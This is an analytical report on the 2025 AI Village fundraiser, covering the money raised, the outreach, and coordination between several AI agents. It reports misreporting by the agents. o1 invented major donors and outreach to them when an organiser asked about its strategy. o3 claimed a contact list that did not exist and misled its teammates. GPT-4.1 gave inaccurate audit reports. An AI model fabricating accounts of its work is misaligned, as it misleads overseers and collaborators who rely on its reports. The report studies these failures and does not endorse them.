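The earliest totals date from the end of the first week. Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment* reports $257, while Binksmith reports $300 for about the same time. Most later figures come from the agents' notes.

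| Date | Total raised | Share of final total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| After about a week | $257 | 13% | Digital Watch |
| After about a week | $300 | 15% | Binksmith |
| By about 14 April | $355 | 18% | GPT-4o's notes |
| About 15 April | $400 | 20% | o1's notes |
| 23 April | $1,678 (probably $1,704) | 85–86% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes |
| 9 May | $1,984 | 100% | Final appeal |

By these figures, about 64% of the money arrived between 15 and 23 April, and about 15% arrived after Gemini replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April. The corrected total for 23 April changes these shares to 66% and 14%. The final total was 28.3% of the $7,000 goal.

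The two pages did very differently in the last two weeks:

| Charity | 23 April | 9 May | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller International | $1,451 from 16 supporters | $1,481 from 17 supporters | $30 from 1 supporter |
| Malaria Consortium | $253 from 4 supporters | $503 from 9 supporters | $250 from 5 supporters |

Donations to Helen Keller International had almost stopped by the time Gemini joined. The second page brought in nearly all the money after that. It may have reached people who could not use the first page, or donors may have preferred the charity that was further from its goal.

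No account of the campaign explains the jump in donations in April. The page for Helen Keller International had at most $400 on 15 April and $1,451 eight days later, so at least $1,051 arrived in between. Only 16 supporters had given to it by the end of that period, and at least one of them had donated in the first week. The later money therefore came from at most 15 people, who gave an average of at least $70 each. The true average was probably higher, since the earlier money likely came from several people. A few large donations could account for most of the jump.

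Those donors were probably viewers. When AI Digest compared the 2025 and 2026 campaigns, it named viewers as the main source of donations in 2025. Digital Watch reports the same about the first week. Two of the four listed donations to Malaria Consortium came with messages, "Good work, agents!" and "Good job Claude!", which praise the fundraisers without mentioning malaria. However, the organisers never asked donors why they gave.

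It is harder to say why viewers gave so much more in that period. The agents held their Twitter question session on 14 April, just before the jump, and had also sent a press release. A viewer had offered to match donations, but it is unclear whether they did. GPT-4.1 and o3 joined on 15 and 16 April, but nothing connects either to a particular donation. o1 had invented the "major donors" it described to an organiser, so they can't explain the increase.

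Poor records may also explain part of the jump. o1's notes include GPT-4.1 as a teammate, so o1 must have updated them on 15 April, but it could have copied the $400 figure from an older version. In that case, some of the money arrived before 15 April and the jump was less sudden than it looks.

### How much did the agents earn per hour?

A post on the EA Forum put the agents' earnings at $8.27 per agent-hour. It divided the $1,984 by 240 hours, assuming that four agents worked two hours a day for 30 days.

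The assumption is close but slightly low. AI Digest's timeline gives 66 "agent hours" for the campaign, but these must be hours that the village ran, because the three agents that left early had already logged 90 hours between them. Four agents working for 66 hours would make 264 agent-hours, or $7.52 per agent-hour. Excluding the around ten hours when GPT-4o paused itself raises the figure to about $7.80.

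The organisers put the cost at about $3,700 a month, so the 38 days cost roughly $4,600, or more than $2 for every dollar raised, excluding the developers' time.

The average also hides how unevenly the money came in. o1 had logged 30 hours when it left and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42, which gives a rough count of how long the village ran in each period:

| Period | Hours the village ran | Money raised | Raised per hour |
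|---|---|---|---|
| 2–15 April | 30 | $400 | $13 |
| 16–23 April | 12 | $1,304 | $109 |
| 24 April–9 May | 24 | $280 | $12 |

These rates are for the whole team and use the corrected total for 23 April. People could donate at any time, including when the agents were off, so the rates don't measure what an hour of work produced. Donations came in about as slowly before the jump as after it, so the low total after 24 April is poor evidence that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini hurt the fundraiser.

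## Who reached out to the public?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the outreach that reached the public. It ran the Twitter account, hosted a question session there, posted on the EA Forum and sent out a press release. o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet spent days on Reddit and press outreach with little success. o3 later made images for the others to use. Nobody can trace a donation to any one of these channels.

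### Twitter

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already posting regular updates in the first week, according to Binksmith, and it was the only agent that kept a social media account going. The account had 177 followers by 23 April, according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes. That is about eight new followers a day. AI Digest later put the 2025 following in the hundreds, compared with barely ten for GPT-5.4 in the 2026 charity campaign.

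The contrast is weak evidence of how well the two models tweet. In 2025 the village was new, and viewers could talk to the agents in the chat, so many of Claude's followers may have found the account through the stream. By 2026 the organisers had closed the chat to viewers and fewer people were watching. Nobody has published a breakdown of where the followers came from.

The organisers have also said that Twitter, like Reddit, suspended the agents for being bots, but they did not name the account or give a date. If it was Claude's main account, the suspension can't have lasted, because Claude continued its Twitter campaign. It could also have been an account that another agent tried to open or use. GPT-4.1 started creating one and gave up, and Tekofsky mentions the agents making memes for "each other's social media accounts", which suggests that more than one existed.

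The question session took place on 14 April (Day 13), with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as host. GPT-4o's log, on AI Digest's page about the model, lists five computer sessions connected with it:

| Start time | Title of GPT-4o's session |
|---|---|
| 18:31 | Update and prepare for AMA |
| 18:35 | Monitor Twitter AMA |
| 18:43 | Monitor Twitter AMA and respond |
| 18:58 | Check unanswered AMA questions |
| 19:06 | Twitter AMA responses |

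This is the best evidence that two agents worked on the same public event at the same time, one hosting and the other watching for questions. It is less clear whether GPT-4o answered anyone. To reply as the campaign, it would have had to log in to Claude's account from GPT-4o's computer, and Twitter had blocked o1 when it tried to log in to an account. GPT-4o could instead have drafted answers for Claude or replied from an account of its own.

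The titles show only what GPT-4o intended to do, and it often did something else. The machine-written story on the same page describes GPT-4o repeatedly opening XPaint, a drawing program, when it meant to check its email.

There is no count of how many people asked questions. The donation total in the agents' notes rose by only $45 around the time of the session, and the large jump came over the following eight days. Someone who read the answers on 14 April could have donated later that week, but so could anyone who was watching the stream.

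### Reddit

o1's job as "Reddit ambassador" started with comment karma, the points a Reddit account gains when other users vote for its comments. Many of Reddit's topic forums restrict new accounts with little karma. Reddit suspended o1 before it could post about the fundraiser.

Even collecting karma went slowly. According to AI Digest, o1 needed five attempts to post one comment, which began "I am o1—thank you for the shoutout!" It was replying in a thread that compared o1 favourably with o3-mini, another OpenAI model. As planned, the comment didn't mention the charity, but it revealed that an AI was running the account. Reddit then suspended the account for being a bot.

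Some of o1's earlier comments had been visible only to o1. Reddit can hide a suspicious account's comments from everyone except their author, so o1 may have posted some of the "failed" comments correctly, only for Reddit to filter them out. AI Digest treats the problem as part of o1's general trouble with websites, which was frequent.

The obstacle seems to have affected the whole team. GPT-4o also tried to use Reddit over several days and hit a "network security" block each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reported a network security block when it emailed the village's help address about o1's suspension. The agents' computers were all rented servers, and Reddit may have been refusing traffic from them. If so, giving Reddit to another agent would not have helped.

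According to GPT-4o's notes, the team concentrated on "platforms like Twitter due to technical issues with Reddit" and also considered the Soyjak website, an imageboard, as a smaller place to promote the fundraiser. The agents decided it was unsuitable for a professional campaign.

The o1 agent worked at its Reddit role for days but never produced an appeal for donations. We can infer little from this about whether o1 was the right agent for the job.

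### The EA Forum

The agents posted on the EA Forum at least twice. The first post was up by about 14 April, when GPT-4o recorded in its notes that the team had outlined its donor rewards there. The second was the closing appeal of 9 May, which has a title beginning *FINAL HOURS* and opens with the line "Last Chance to Make a Difference!"

Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "an EA Forum post" but doesn't specify which one. If she means the first, Claude published a plan that GPT-4o had written, which would be one of the few times an agent made another agent's writing public. If she means the second, it is unclear who posted the first.

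The forum was a sensible choice because many of its readers already know GiveWell and accept its way of comparing charities, so the agents did not have to argue for the method. But these readers also know they can give to these charities at any time, so the agents could only offer them the novelty of a fundraiser run by AI. The text of the closing appeal never mentions AI. Readers would have had to infer it from the account name or from the words "claude-sonnet" in the donation links.

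Readers mostly ignored the appeal. A forum user who later wrote about the campaign found that the appeal had no upvotes on 30 May, three weeks after it was posted, and two upvotes some time later. Its only comment was the warning about JustGiving's fees.

The appeal also seems to have raised nothing. It gave the total in the campaign's "final hours" as $1,984, which was also the final total. JustGiving's page for Helen Keller International still shows the $1,481 quoted in the appeal. Readers may have seen little point in helping a campaign that was at 28% of its goal with a few hours left. There are no figures for what the first post raised, and no account of how readers received it.

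### The press release

Three agents worked on a press release. Oddly, o1 was trying to email one to newspapers before Claude 3.5 Sonnet began announcing that it had finished drafting one.

o1's attempts lasted six days, according to AI Digest. Its last recorded session on the task was on 14 April, so it probably started around 9 April. The task was to send one email with a PDF attached. o1 entered the wrong recipient, corrected it and lost the subject line. It attached the wrong type of file. It opened the window for inserting a photo instead of the one for attaching a document. When it wrote to the Swiss news outlet Blick, it had the right address and the text was in place, but the subject line kept ending up in the "To" field, and the session finished with the email unsent.

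o1's session log suggests that it sent a press release, though the machine-written story on its page leaves the impression that it never sent anything. On 14 April o1 opened a session called "Send press release email attachment". The next day it checked for responses, looked through quarantined mail for a bounce from press@localnews.com, and looked for "more local media outlets". An agent would only do these things if it believed it had sent the release to somebody. Its notes also list "the distribution of a press release" among the campaign's finished work.

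o1 probably did send at least one email, then, but perhaps to nobody. "press@localnews.com" looks like a placeholder, the kind of address a language model would produce when it needs a newspaper's email and doesn't have one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same sort of mistake with its thank-you email to donors.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet got stuck on its press release around Day 13 (14 April). AI Digest describes it announcing for days, in identical words, that it had just finished drafting a release about "our unique position as AI agents". It would then say that the next step was to format the text for the media, open a computer session, and come back with the same announcement. It wrote, "I notice I'm repeating myself," but kept doing it. Its notes are a likely cause, since an agent whose notes record a newly finished draft and list formatting as the next step will start from that point every time.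 There is no sign that it finished the formatting before it left on 24 April.

Tekofsky doesn't say when Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent out its press release or who received it.

The press release o1 mentioned and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's draft were probably not identical, though the evidence is thin. o1 wrote of "our press release", which implies a text that belonged to the team, and its subject line, "AI-Led Fundraiser for Helen Keller International", has the same angle as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's draft. However, o1 had something to attach several days before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loop began, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was either reworking an existing release or writing a second one.

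Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have sent either of these versions, or its own. In its notes from about 15 April, o1 described the release as distributed, and it may have meant Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mailing rather than its own efforts. If so, the mailing had happened by then, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet spent its last week formatting a document that a teammate had already sent out.

No known news story came from the agents' outreach. The Digital Watch article about the village gives the fundraising total after about a week, when o1 was probably only starting on its email. The organisers published their launch post that week, which is a likelier reason for the coverage.

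### o3's images

When o3, an OpenAI model, replaced o1 on 16 April, it began making images for the other agents, a job that needed no social media account. It made them in Canva, an online design tool, and in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which it used through a web browser. The agents had their usual trouble sharing files, but o3 eventually got the images to the others.

Tekofsky calls o3 "The Artist" and says it specialised in making images during the fundraiser. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have used the images on its Twitter account, but it is unclear how many of them anyone posted.

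AI Digest's page about o3 has a machine-written story that describes it as an infrastructure specialist "from the very start". The story reflects o3's whole stay in the AI Village, which lasted more than seven months and totaled 520 hours. About 36 of those hours, or 7%, went to the fundraiser, assuming o3 worked about two hours on each of the campaign's 18 remaining weekdays.

The story supports its "very start" claim with a donation tracker, online forms, websites published through the hosting service Netlify, and automated jobs on the code-sharing site GitHub, but only the tracker clearly belongs to the fundraiser. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents were publishing personal websites through Netlify in October, and o3's form that nobody else could open dates from August.

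Neither label describes a fixed trait. In a September 2025 questionnaire, o3 called itself "equal parts librarian and street artist", which would fit either account.

### Which roles did the agents carry out?

| Outreach role | Agent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Running the Twitter account | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Carried out through the whole campaign |
| Hosting the question session | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Carried out on 14 April |
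| Monitoring the question session | GPT-4o | Attempted; unclear whether it answered anyone |
| Posting on the EA Forum | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, possibly others | At least two posts |
| Sending a press release | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sent; no known coverage |
| Emailing newspapers | o1 | Six days of failures, then perhaps one email |
| Formatting the press release | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apparently never finished |
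| Reddit ambassador | o1 | At least one comment, no appeal, then suspended |
| Making images | o3 | Carried out; use unclear |
| Second Twitter account | GPT-4.1 | Abandoned |
| Rewards for donors | GPT-4o | Announced; no sign that anyone received one |
| Contact with major donors | o1 | Invented |

The last row is the clearest case of an agent describing work it never did, since neither the donors o1 described nor its outreach to them existed. When Adam asked o1 about its fundraising strategy, it described three philanthropists who had supported Helen Keller International before and a family foundation interested in global health. When pressed further, o1 said that it could not confirm or deny any identities.

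Claude 3.7 Sonnet filled nearly every role that an agent clearly carried out. The main exception was image-making, which o3 did. This was partly because Claude stayed for the whole campaign and held the Twitter login from the first day. Claude was also better at sending emails and publishing posts than o1, although both were there for the first two weeks and had the same kind of computer.

### Did the outreach bring in donations?

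The agents' outreach may have brought in some of the money, but the records don't link any donation to a tweet, post or email. The JustGiving page for Helen Keller International separates online from offline donations but doesn't show how donors found it. The two donors' messages in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes don't mention how they found it either.

AI Digest's timeline, a machine-written summary, credits the $1,984 to "creative Twitter campaigns and direct outreach" but gives no evidence. Tekofsky's view that viewers were the main source deserves more weight. The two explanations can overlap, since someone who discovered the village through one of Claude's tweets, watched for a while and then donated would count under both.

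The donors were probably people who already watched the agents every day, rather than people who knew the campaign only from its tweets. By 23 April the two donation pages had 20 supporters between them, and the Twitter account had 177 followers. If all the donors had come from Twitter, about one follower in nine would have given money, which would be a remarkably high rate for people who had seen only the tweets.

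The 2026 campaign suggests the same thing. According to AI Digest, the agents that year made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total. Their material was better than in 2025, but their human audience was smaller. They aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, so the result doesn't show how much the same material would have raised if they had promoted it mainly to people.

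## Where did the division of labour break down?

Trouble with web pages and website blocks stopped more of the agents' work than poor coordination did. The two overlap, though, because sharing files was one of the agents' hardest tasks, and they only had to do it because they were a team.

### Passing files between agents

On the first day, GPT-4o had trouble giving its teammates access to a document through Google's sharing dialog. It entered their email addresses incorrectly, then tried them one at a time. This worked for o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in turn, and AI Digest describes GPT-4o reporting each success to the group. The document reached everyone, but it took hours, and there is no account of a teammate using it.

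Claude 3.5 Sonnet struggled with the same dialog. According to AI Digest, it typed the addresses into the message field, started again and got stuck behind pop-up windows. It succeeded after Zak, one of the organisers, told it to "just add the email addresses, nothing else".

Most of this effort was unnecessary, since the agents could have pasted their text into the chat. Binksmith told Cognitive Revolution that the agents' prompt mentioned their Google accounts, which he thinks is why they were so keen on Google Docs. When he suggested using the chat instead, they agreed to ban Google Docs but began writing in LibreOffice, an office program on their own computers, which was worse because no teammate could open the files. He doesn't date the episode, but it may have happened after the fundraiser, since AI Digest's timeline mentions trouble with LibreOffice during the agents' holiday of 12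 to 15 May.

GPT-4.1's worst handoff involved a Google Drive link that it tried about 40 times over several days, logging each failure. The count of 40 comes from a machine-written summary and may be rough. GPT-4.1 opened only 98 computer sessions during its time in the Village, so it probably tried the link several times in some of them.

AI Digest says that nobody else could open the link either, so the fault was probably in the link or the file's permissions. Trying again could not fix that. Someone with control of the file had to share it again or paste its contents into the chat. On 15 April, GPT-4.1's first day, o1 opened a session to fix Drive sharing for its new teammate, but it is unclear whether o1 was working on the same file or whether the fix worked.

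An image is harder to pass on because nobody can type it into a text chat. After the usual methods failed, Gemini 2.5 Pro shared the social media banner by uploading it to LimeWire, a file-sharing service. Such services usually produce a link that anyone can open, so the sender doesn't have to enter addresses or set permissions for each teammate. Tekofsky calls this Gemini's greatest achievement of the campaign.

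The LimeWire workaround solved the problem for one image, but there is no sign that the agents made it their normal way of sharing files. Tekofsky also describes frequent document-sharing trouble in the campaign's last days, after Gemini had joined.

### Waiting for o3's drafts

On Day 34 (5 May), GPT-4.1 waited for the email drafts that o3 had marked "LOCKED". After checking the Gmail drafts folder, it wrote, "Per protocol, I am pausing all review and audit actions". It posted nearly the same message more than 40 times over 30 minutes, about a quarter of the village's running time that day.

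No account describes the protocol GPT-4.1 cited. Gmail can't lock a draft against other people, so the lock was probably just a word o3 had typed somewhere. If GPT-4.1 was looking in its own mailbox rather than o3's, it could never have learned from the folder that the wait was over.

o3 had some reason to mark the drafts, because two agents editing or sending the same email could confuse the recipient. It may also have been claiming more control than it needed. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, describes an "assumption of ownership" in o3's later behaviour. For instance, o3 insisted that it owned a survey account belonging to one of the Claude Opus agents. In either case, the arrangement needed a way to end, such as a time limit or a direct question to o3. AI Digest mentions neither, and doesn't say how the wait finished.

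The flood of messages had more to do with GPT-4.1 than with the lock. During the village's next big goal, GPT-4.1 posted the results of an accessibility check about 15 times in a row, though nobody was blocking it. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* describes Gemini also repeating itself in later goals, posting "I will wait…" hundreds of times and sometimes pointing out that it was in a loop while continuing it.

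Instead of announcing that it was waiting, GPT-4.1 could have paused itself, as GPT-4o had done in the first week. The organisers eventually asked GPT-4.1 to pause because they thought it was getting in the other agents' way.

### GPT-4o's pauses

GPT-4o first paused itself for a few seconds, then for a minute, and then, at the start of one day's run, for 12 hours. The village ran for only about two hours a day, so GPT-4o missed that whole run. Binksmith wrote at the time that the organisers didn't know why GPT-4o was pausing, and Tekofsky still had no explanation after the campaign. According to Tekofsky, GPT-4o kept pausing itself on successive days until GPT-4.1 replaced it.

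According to the activity counts, GPT-4o was active for an average of 1.5 hours a day over its 12 days, compared with 2.3 hours a day for o1. If GPT-4o could have worked as long as o1 each day, it lost about a third of its possible working time.

GPT-4o may have paused because somebody asked it to rest. It was very compliant, and when Zak told it on the first day to stop using its computer, it stopped immediately. Tekofsky mentions viewers reminding agents to take breaks. However, the organisers could read the chat too, and could easily have spotted a viewer's request just before a 12-hour pause. AI Digest's dataset lists pausing and waiting as separate kinds of action, so a researcher could check what came before each pause, but nobody has published such a check.

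The pauses seem to have done the team little direct harm. There is no record of another agent asking GPT-4o for anything or waiting for it. The team mainly lost some of the work a fourth agent could have done.

### False reports

An agent could see its own screen, its own notes and the group chat, but not a teammate's screen. An agent reporting on a teammate's work therefore had to rely mostly on the teammate's posts, unless the work was on a public page or in a file the agent could open. These posts were a poor basis for the job GPT-4.1 gave itself. Its last saved notes, written after the fundraiser, list its duties as auditing and logging "all agent/system actions, status, and blockers".

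Tekofsky gives no examples of GPT-4.1's incorrect reports about other agents, so it is unclear whether GPT-4.1 invented details or repeated a teammate's false claims. Its reports would need checking in the first case, and it would need access to better evidence in the second.

o1's invented major donors are easier to follow. The other agents could read o1's claims to Adam in the chat, but there is no sign that they planned around the promised money. The published part of o1's own last notes includes a viewer's offer to match donations and leaves the philanthropists out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes don't mention them either.

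A false report did much more damage during the agents' next big goal, organising an event. o3 claimed to have a 93-person contact list that did not exist. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the other agents went along with the claim until they all believed it, which wasted more than eight hours. Binksmith attributes this to the agents copying o3's claims into their notes, so that the claims came back in every later prompt.

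o3 may have started by fooling itself. It often filled gaps with made-up placeholder data. Tekofsky suspects that when o3 later shortened its notes, it dropped the warning that the data was fake. Her team compared the models and found that o3 did this far more than the others. It is unclear whether o1's donors began in the same way.

The village's agents rarely stated a plan to deceive when they made false claims. Tekofsky's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning from 2025 and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. That count is a minimum, because an agent can deceive without stating its intention. In the fundraiser, a false report would have misled a teammate who read it, whether or not the deception was intended.

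### Dropped tasks

GPT-4.1 started to create a Twitter account but abandoned it. Tekofsky doesn't say when or why. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already running one for the campaign, so a second account might not have added much, and abandoning it may have been better than spending days on it.

GPT-4.1's habit of dropping tasks was probably not unusual. AI Digest estimates how often each agent carried out the requests it received from other agents. o1 and GPT-4o received too few to include:

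| Agent | Requests received | Agreed | Followed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 96% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 116 | 99% | 81% |
| o3 | 51 | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 450 | 96% | 88% |

The last three agents stayed for months after the fundraiser, so most of their requests came from later goals. The gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also small, equal to only one or two of GPT-4.1's 24 requests. The counts leave out tasks that agents chose for themselves, which made up most of their work in the fundraiser. When an agent dropped such a task, no teammate was waiting for the result or likely to ask about it.

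Tasks could also get lost when the organisers replaced an agent. GPT-4o's promised donor rewards may have been lost this way. A departing agent's notes did not automatically pass to its successor, so the remaining agents had to brief the newcomer. Binksmith says they sent short, friendly introductions with few details. He thought pasting their entire notes into the chat would have been much more effective.

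### Duplicated tasks

Duplicated work sometimes gave the team a backup. Both Claudes tried to open the first JustGiving page, and one succeeded. Similarly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent out a press release after o1 had spent days failing to email one.

If two agents each have a 50% chance of completing a task and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. A second agent helps less when the same obstacle stops both, as Reddit's network block did with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

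Duplicated work can also catch mistakes, but only if the agents compare their results. At least four agents tracked donations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet started its last four recorded sessions to check them, yet the totals in its last notes didn't add up. Without opening a browser, a teammate could have found the error by comparing the sum of the two charities' totals with the combined figure.

A later goal shows how agents can benefit from copying each other. In August 2025 the agents competed to complete as many online games as they could in a week. When an agent announced that it was beating a game, others switched to it. Tekofsky reports that the copiers scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the goal without the shared chat, the agents stuck with whatever game they found first. In the fundraiser, the agents rarely had a success to copy, and one of the few,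 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Twitter account, was tied to a single login.

### The belief in a shared computer

On Day 35 (6 May), three days before the campaign ended, the agents discovered that they each had their own computer. Tekofsky doesn't say how they found out. Their earlier belief that they shared a computer was an easy mistake to make, because each agent could see only its own desktop.

The agents' belief that they shared one computer seems to have had little effect on how they coordinated. They used their computers at the same time for weeks, whereas people sharing one would have to take turns. They also shared documents by email address from the first day, which would make little sense if they thought they had one set of files and one account. They may have understood that their Google accounts were separate but been wrong about the machines.

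The locked drafts are the best evidence that the agents' belief in a shared computer mattered. An agent that thought the whole team used one computer might expect to find o3's drafts in the mailbox on its own screen, and might leave them alone while o3 was working. The agents learned the next day that they did not all share a computer, so the long wait may have helped them notice. However, no account connects the wait to the discovery, and o3 could have asked a teammate to keep away from its drafts even if no one had been confused about the computers.

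The agents still had trouble sharing files after they learned that their computers were separate. They were still having problems with Google Drive on 10 May. If the LibreOffice episode did happen during the May holiday, they were saving files where no teammate could reach them about a week after that discovery.

### Coordination or web pages?

One way to separate the causes is to ask whether an agent working alone would have had the same problem.

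| Case | Problem an agent would also have alone | Problem that came from working as a team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's document | Filling in a web form | Sharing text that it could have pasted into the chat |
| GPT-4.1's broken link | Repeating a failed action | Nobody repaired the link |
| The locked drafts | Repeating the same message | Waiting for o3 with no agreed end |
| GPT-4o's pauses | Pausing for no known reason | None known |
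| o1's invented donors | Making up facts | None known |
| o1's press release email | Using Gmail's form | Overlapping with the Claudes' work |
| Reddit | Network block, suspension | None known |

Most of the failures that kept work from reaching the public are in the middle column. o1 could not send its email to Blick from Gmail because the subject line was in the wrong field, and better coordination would not have fixed that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not get past JustGiving's robot check. Reddit blocked or suspended the agents, which would have stopped even an agent that clicked accurately every time.

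The organisers gave a similar diagnosis. In mid-2025, Binksmith named two big problems, and neither was coordination. The agents had trouble operating a computer, especially making sense of what was on the screen, and they had poor situational awareness, by which he meant that they seldom noticed their weaknesses and worked around them. He said GPT-4o could use individual tools but could not string actions together to get past an obstacle. Tekofsky also calls working through on-screen buttons and menus a weak point of models from early 2025, and suggests that an agent that can send email through a direct software connection might still struggle with Gmail's web page.

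The organisers later tried something close to this. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model that joined in late 2025, can't process images, so they gave it a script for using Gmail through typed commands. Binksmith says it manages pretty well, though it sometimes asks other agents to do tasks that need a screen. DeepSeek-V3.2 is also newer than o1, so the script may not be the only reason it does well.

The evidence probably somewhat understates the coordination problems, because it is easier to see in a replay that an agent has clicked the wrong button than that two agents have planned the same work or that nobody has read a document.

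The organisers have also given a few of the village's goals to a single agent, and Tekofsky reports that it was typically about as effective as the whole village. She doesn't say whether the fundraiser was one of those goals. In mid-2025, Binksmith had said that one agent might be more cost-efficient because it wouldn't have to coordinate with others.

Trouble with websites, rather than poor coordination, accounts for most of the outreach that the agents never sent. A lone agent would have met the same forms, robot checks and blocks. Poor coordination does help explain why four agents did not get much more done than one capable agent might have.

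## How far did human viewers and organisers steer the work?

Viewers and organisers often changed what an agent was doing, but they seldom changed which agent held a job. The main exception came when the organisers replaced three of the four original agents. Humans had more influence on the total raised, because most of the money probably came from people watching the stream.

### How the agents could recognise the organisers

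Adam and Zak in the chat were the organisers Adam Binksmith and Zak Miller. Binksmith told Cognitive Revolution that they were often the people there who could fix things, and that Zak built the first version of the village's software. According to AI Digest, Adam announced the agents' next goal in August 2025, a task that fell to the organisers.

The chat didn't label organisers' messages, so the agents had to work out who was who. The agents could use names as a clue, since viewers appeared under names such as GrandPorpoise and ConvincingLark, while organisers used their first names. An agent could also record that a particular person was worth listening to, and GPT-4o's notes mention Zak. Without such a note, an agent had little reason to treat an organiser's instruction differently from a stranger's request.

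The organisers had one practical power that viewers lacked, because they held the agents' Google passwords. Binksmith said in the same interview that they didn't give the agents these passwords, since an agent might reveal one on the live stream. An agent that lost access to its account had to ask for help in the chat or write to the help address. He was speaking after the fundraiser, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already using that address in April. If the same rule applied then, an agent that was logged out couldn't use its email or shared documents until a human logged it back in.

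### Suggestions that served the campaign

In the first week, a viewer suggested a profile picture for the campaign's Twitter account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used ChatGPT to make one, showing four AI agents in the style of Studio Ghibli's animated films, as Binksmith reported at the time. Claude already ran the account, so the suggestion gave it a task without changing its role. The team may also have learned from this that an agent could make images by opening ChatGPT in a browser. o3 later made images this way, but it joined after the picture was made and could have found the method by itself.

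Another viewer, ConvincingLark, offered to match donations. o1's last notes, which AI Digest published in part, describe the offer as a "200% match", meaning ConvincingLark would add $2 for every $1 someone else gave. The published text breaks off after "up to $60", so the limit could have been $60 or a larger number beginning with those digits.

Whether ConvincingLark's limit was $60 or $600 affects how much of the later jump in donations the match could explain. At least $1,051 reached the Helen Keller International page between 15 and 23 April. If ConvincingLark meant to pay at most $60, the match could explain no more than 6% of that, and other donors would have used it up by giving $30. With a $600 limit, the match could explain more than half.

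It is unclear whether ConvincingLark paid anything. o1 called the match a "possibility", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes don't include ConvincingLark among the four donors to Malaria Consortium, but they don't name the 16 supporters of Helen Keller International. The agents may also have lost track of the offer, because the organisers replaced o1 the day after it last updated its notes. The agents' final appeal doesn't mention a matching offer, so other donors may not have known about it.

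### Requests that diverted the agents

Viewers also made requests unrelated to the charities. Tekofsky names the agents that took up some of them, and the machine-written stories on AI Digest's profile pages add others.

| Request | Taken up by | Declined by |
|---|---|---|
| Arkanoid, an arcade game about breaking bricks with a ball | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (made games) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (asked to play) |
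| Watching cat videos | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – |
| Exploring a link between effective altruism and EA Sports | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – |
| Maths tutoring in Spanish | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – |
| A "Hello, World!" program and a Pokémon emulator | GPT-4o | – |
| Controversial tweets | – | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| A four-day itinerary for Warsaw | Agent not named | – |
| An OnlyFans page | Agent not named | – |

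The EA Sports request played on "EA", which is short for effective altruism and also part of the video game brand's name. The OnlyFans page could have raised money, since the site sells subscriptions to its users' content, but Tekofsky lists it among the distractions, and there is no sign that it earned anything.

AI Digest's story about Claude 3.5 Sonnet records it refusing such a request, and no other agent has a recorded refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was inconsistent, though, since it also watched the cat videos and looked into EA Sports. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the stronger fundraisers, also gave in to viewers when it made the Arkanoid games.

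GPT-4o was probably the easiest to divert. According to AI Digest, it would help with almost anything anyone asked, and it tried to download the Pokémon emulator when a troll asked it to. Some requests took very little effort, such as when GrandPorpoise asked whether GPT-4o spoke Spanish and it only had to answer in the chat.

A request that needed a computer took longer. For the three agents that left early, active hours divided by the number of computer sessions average about 8 minutes per session for GPT-4o and 12 to 13 for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A distraction that filled one session therefore took roughly a tenth of a two-hour day. Nobody has counted how many sessions were spent on distractions, and making a game may have taken several.

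None of these requests is known to have become a lasting role. An EA Forum user who criticised the campaign wrote that it was not difficult to divert the agents from their goal. That was true for short detours, but the agents returned to the fundraiser and stayed with it for the whole campaign. The organisers had stated the goal once, at the start, and Binksmith told Cognitive Revolution that the agents' prompt contained no reminder of it. The agents' notes probably helped, because they still mentioned the fundraiser after a viewer's request had dropped out of the recent chat.

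Humans sometimes helped the agents stay on task too. When somebody told o1 to focus, it would apologise and return to work. Binksmith also said that the people who stayed in the chat and wrote most of the messages tended to be helpful, so the list of distractions makes the viewers look worse than they were.

### How the organisers intervened

Most of the organisers' recorded advice was about how to do a task. Zak told Claude 3.5 Sonnet how to fill in Google's sharing form, and Binksmith suggested that agents paste text into the chat instead of sharing documents. Neither piece of advice changed who wrote or read the documents.

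Zak suggested closing unused browser tabs and programs to keep the computers running smoothly. GPT-4o put this in its notes, where it also wrote that it had been "actively managing the browser environment". AI Digest describes GPT-4o ending up in roles focused on checking and system maintenance. A person would probably have acted on the suggestion once, but it seems to have become part of GPT-4o's job because the notes repeated it in every later prompt.

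The organisers also tried to change the agents' priorities by urging them to stop writing reports and trackers, but left them to find something better to do. Tekofsky writes that once the agents did something else, they were still easily distracted by viewers or didn't know which actions would help.

Asking GPT-4.1 to go to sleep was a stronger measure because it removed an agent from the work. Tekofsky doesn't date the request, and GPT-4.1 stayed until 22 May, so the request may have come after the fundraiser.

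GPT-4.1 doesn't seem to have been inactive for long. AI Digest counts 64 active hours over 30 days, or 2.1 hours a day, nearly as much as o1 and well above GPT-4o. During the story project that followed the fundraiser, Zak and a viewer called FunnyMeadowlark had to keep asking GPT-4.1 to stop repeating itself, and it acknowledged each request several times.

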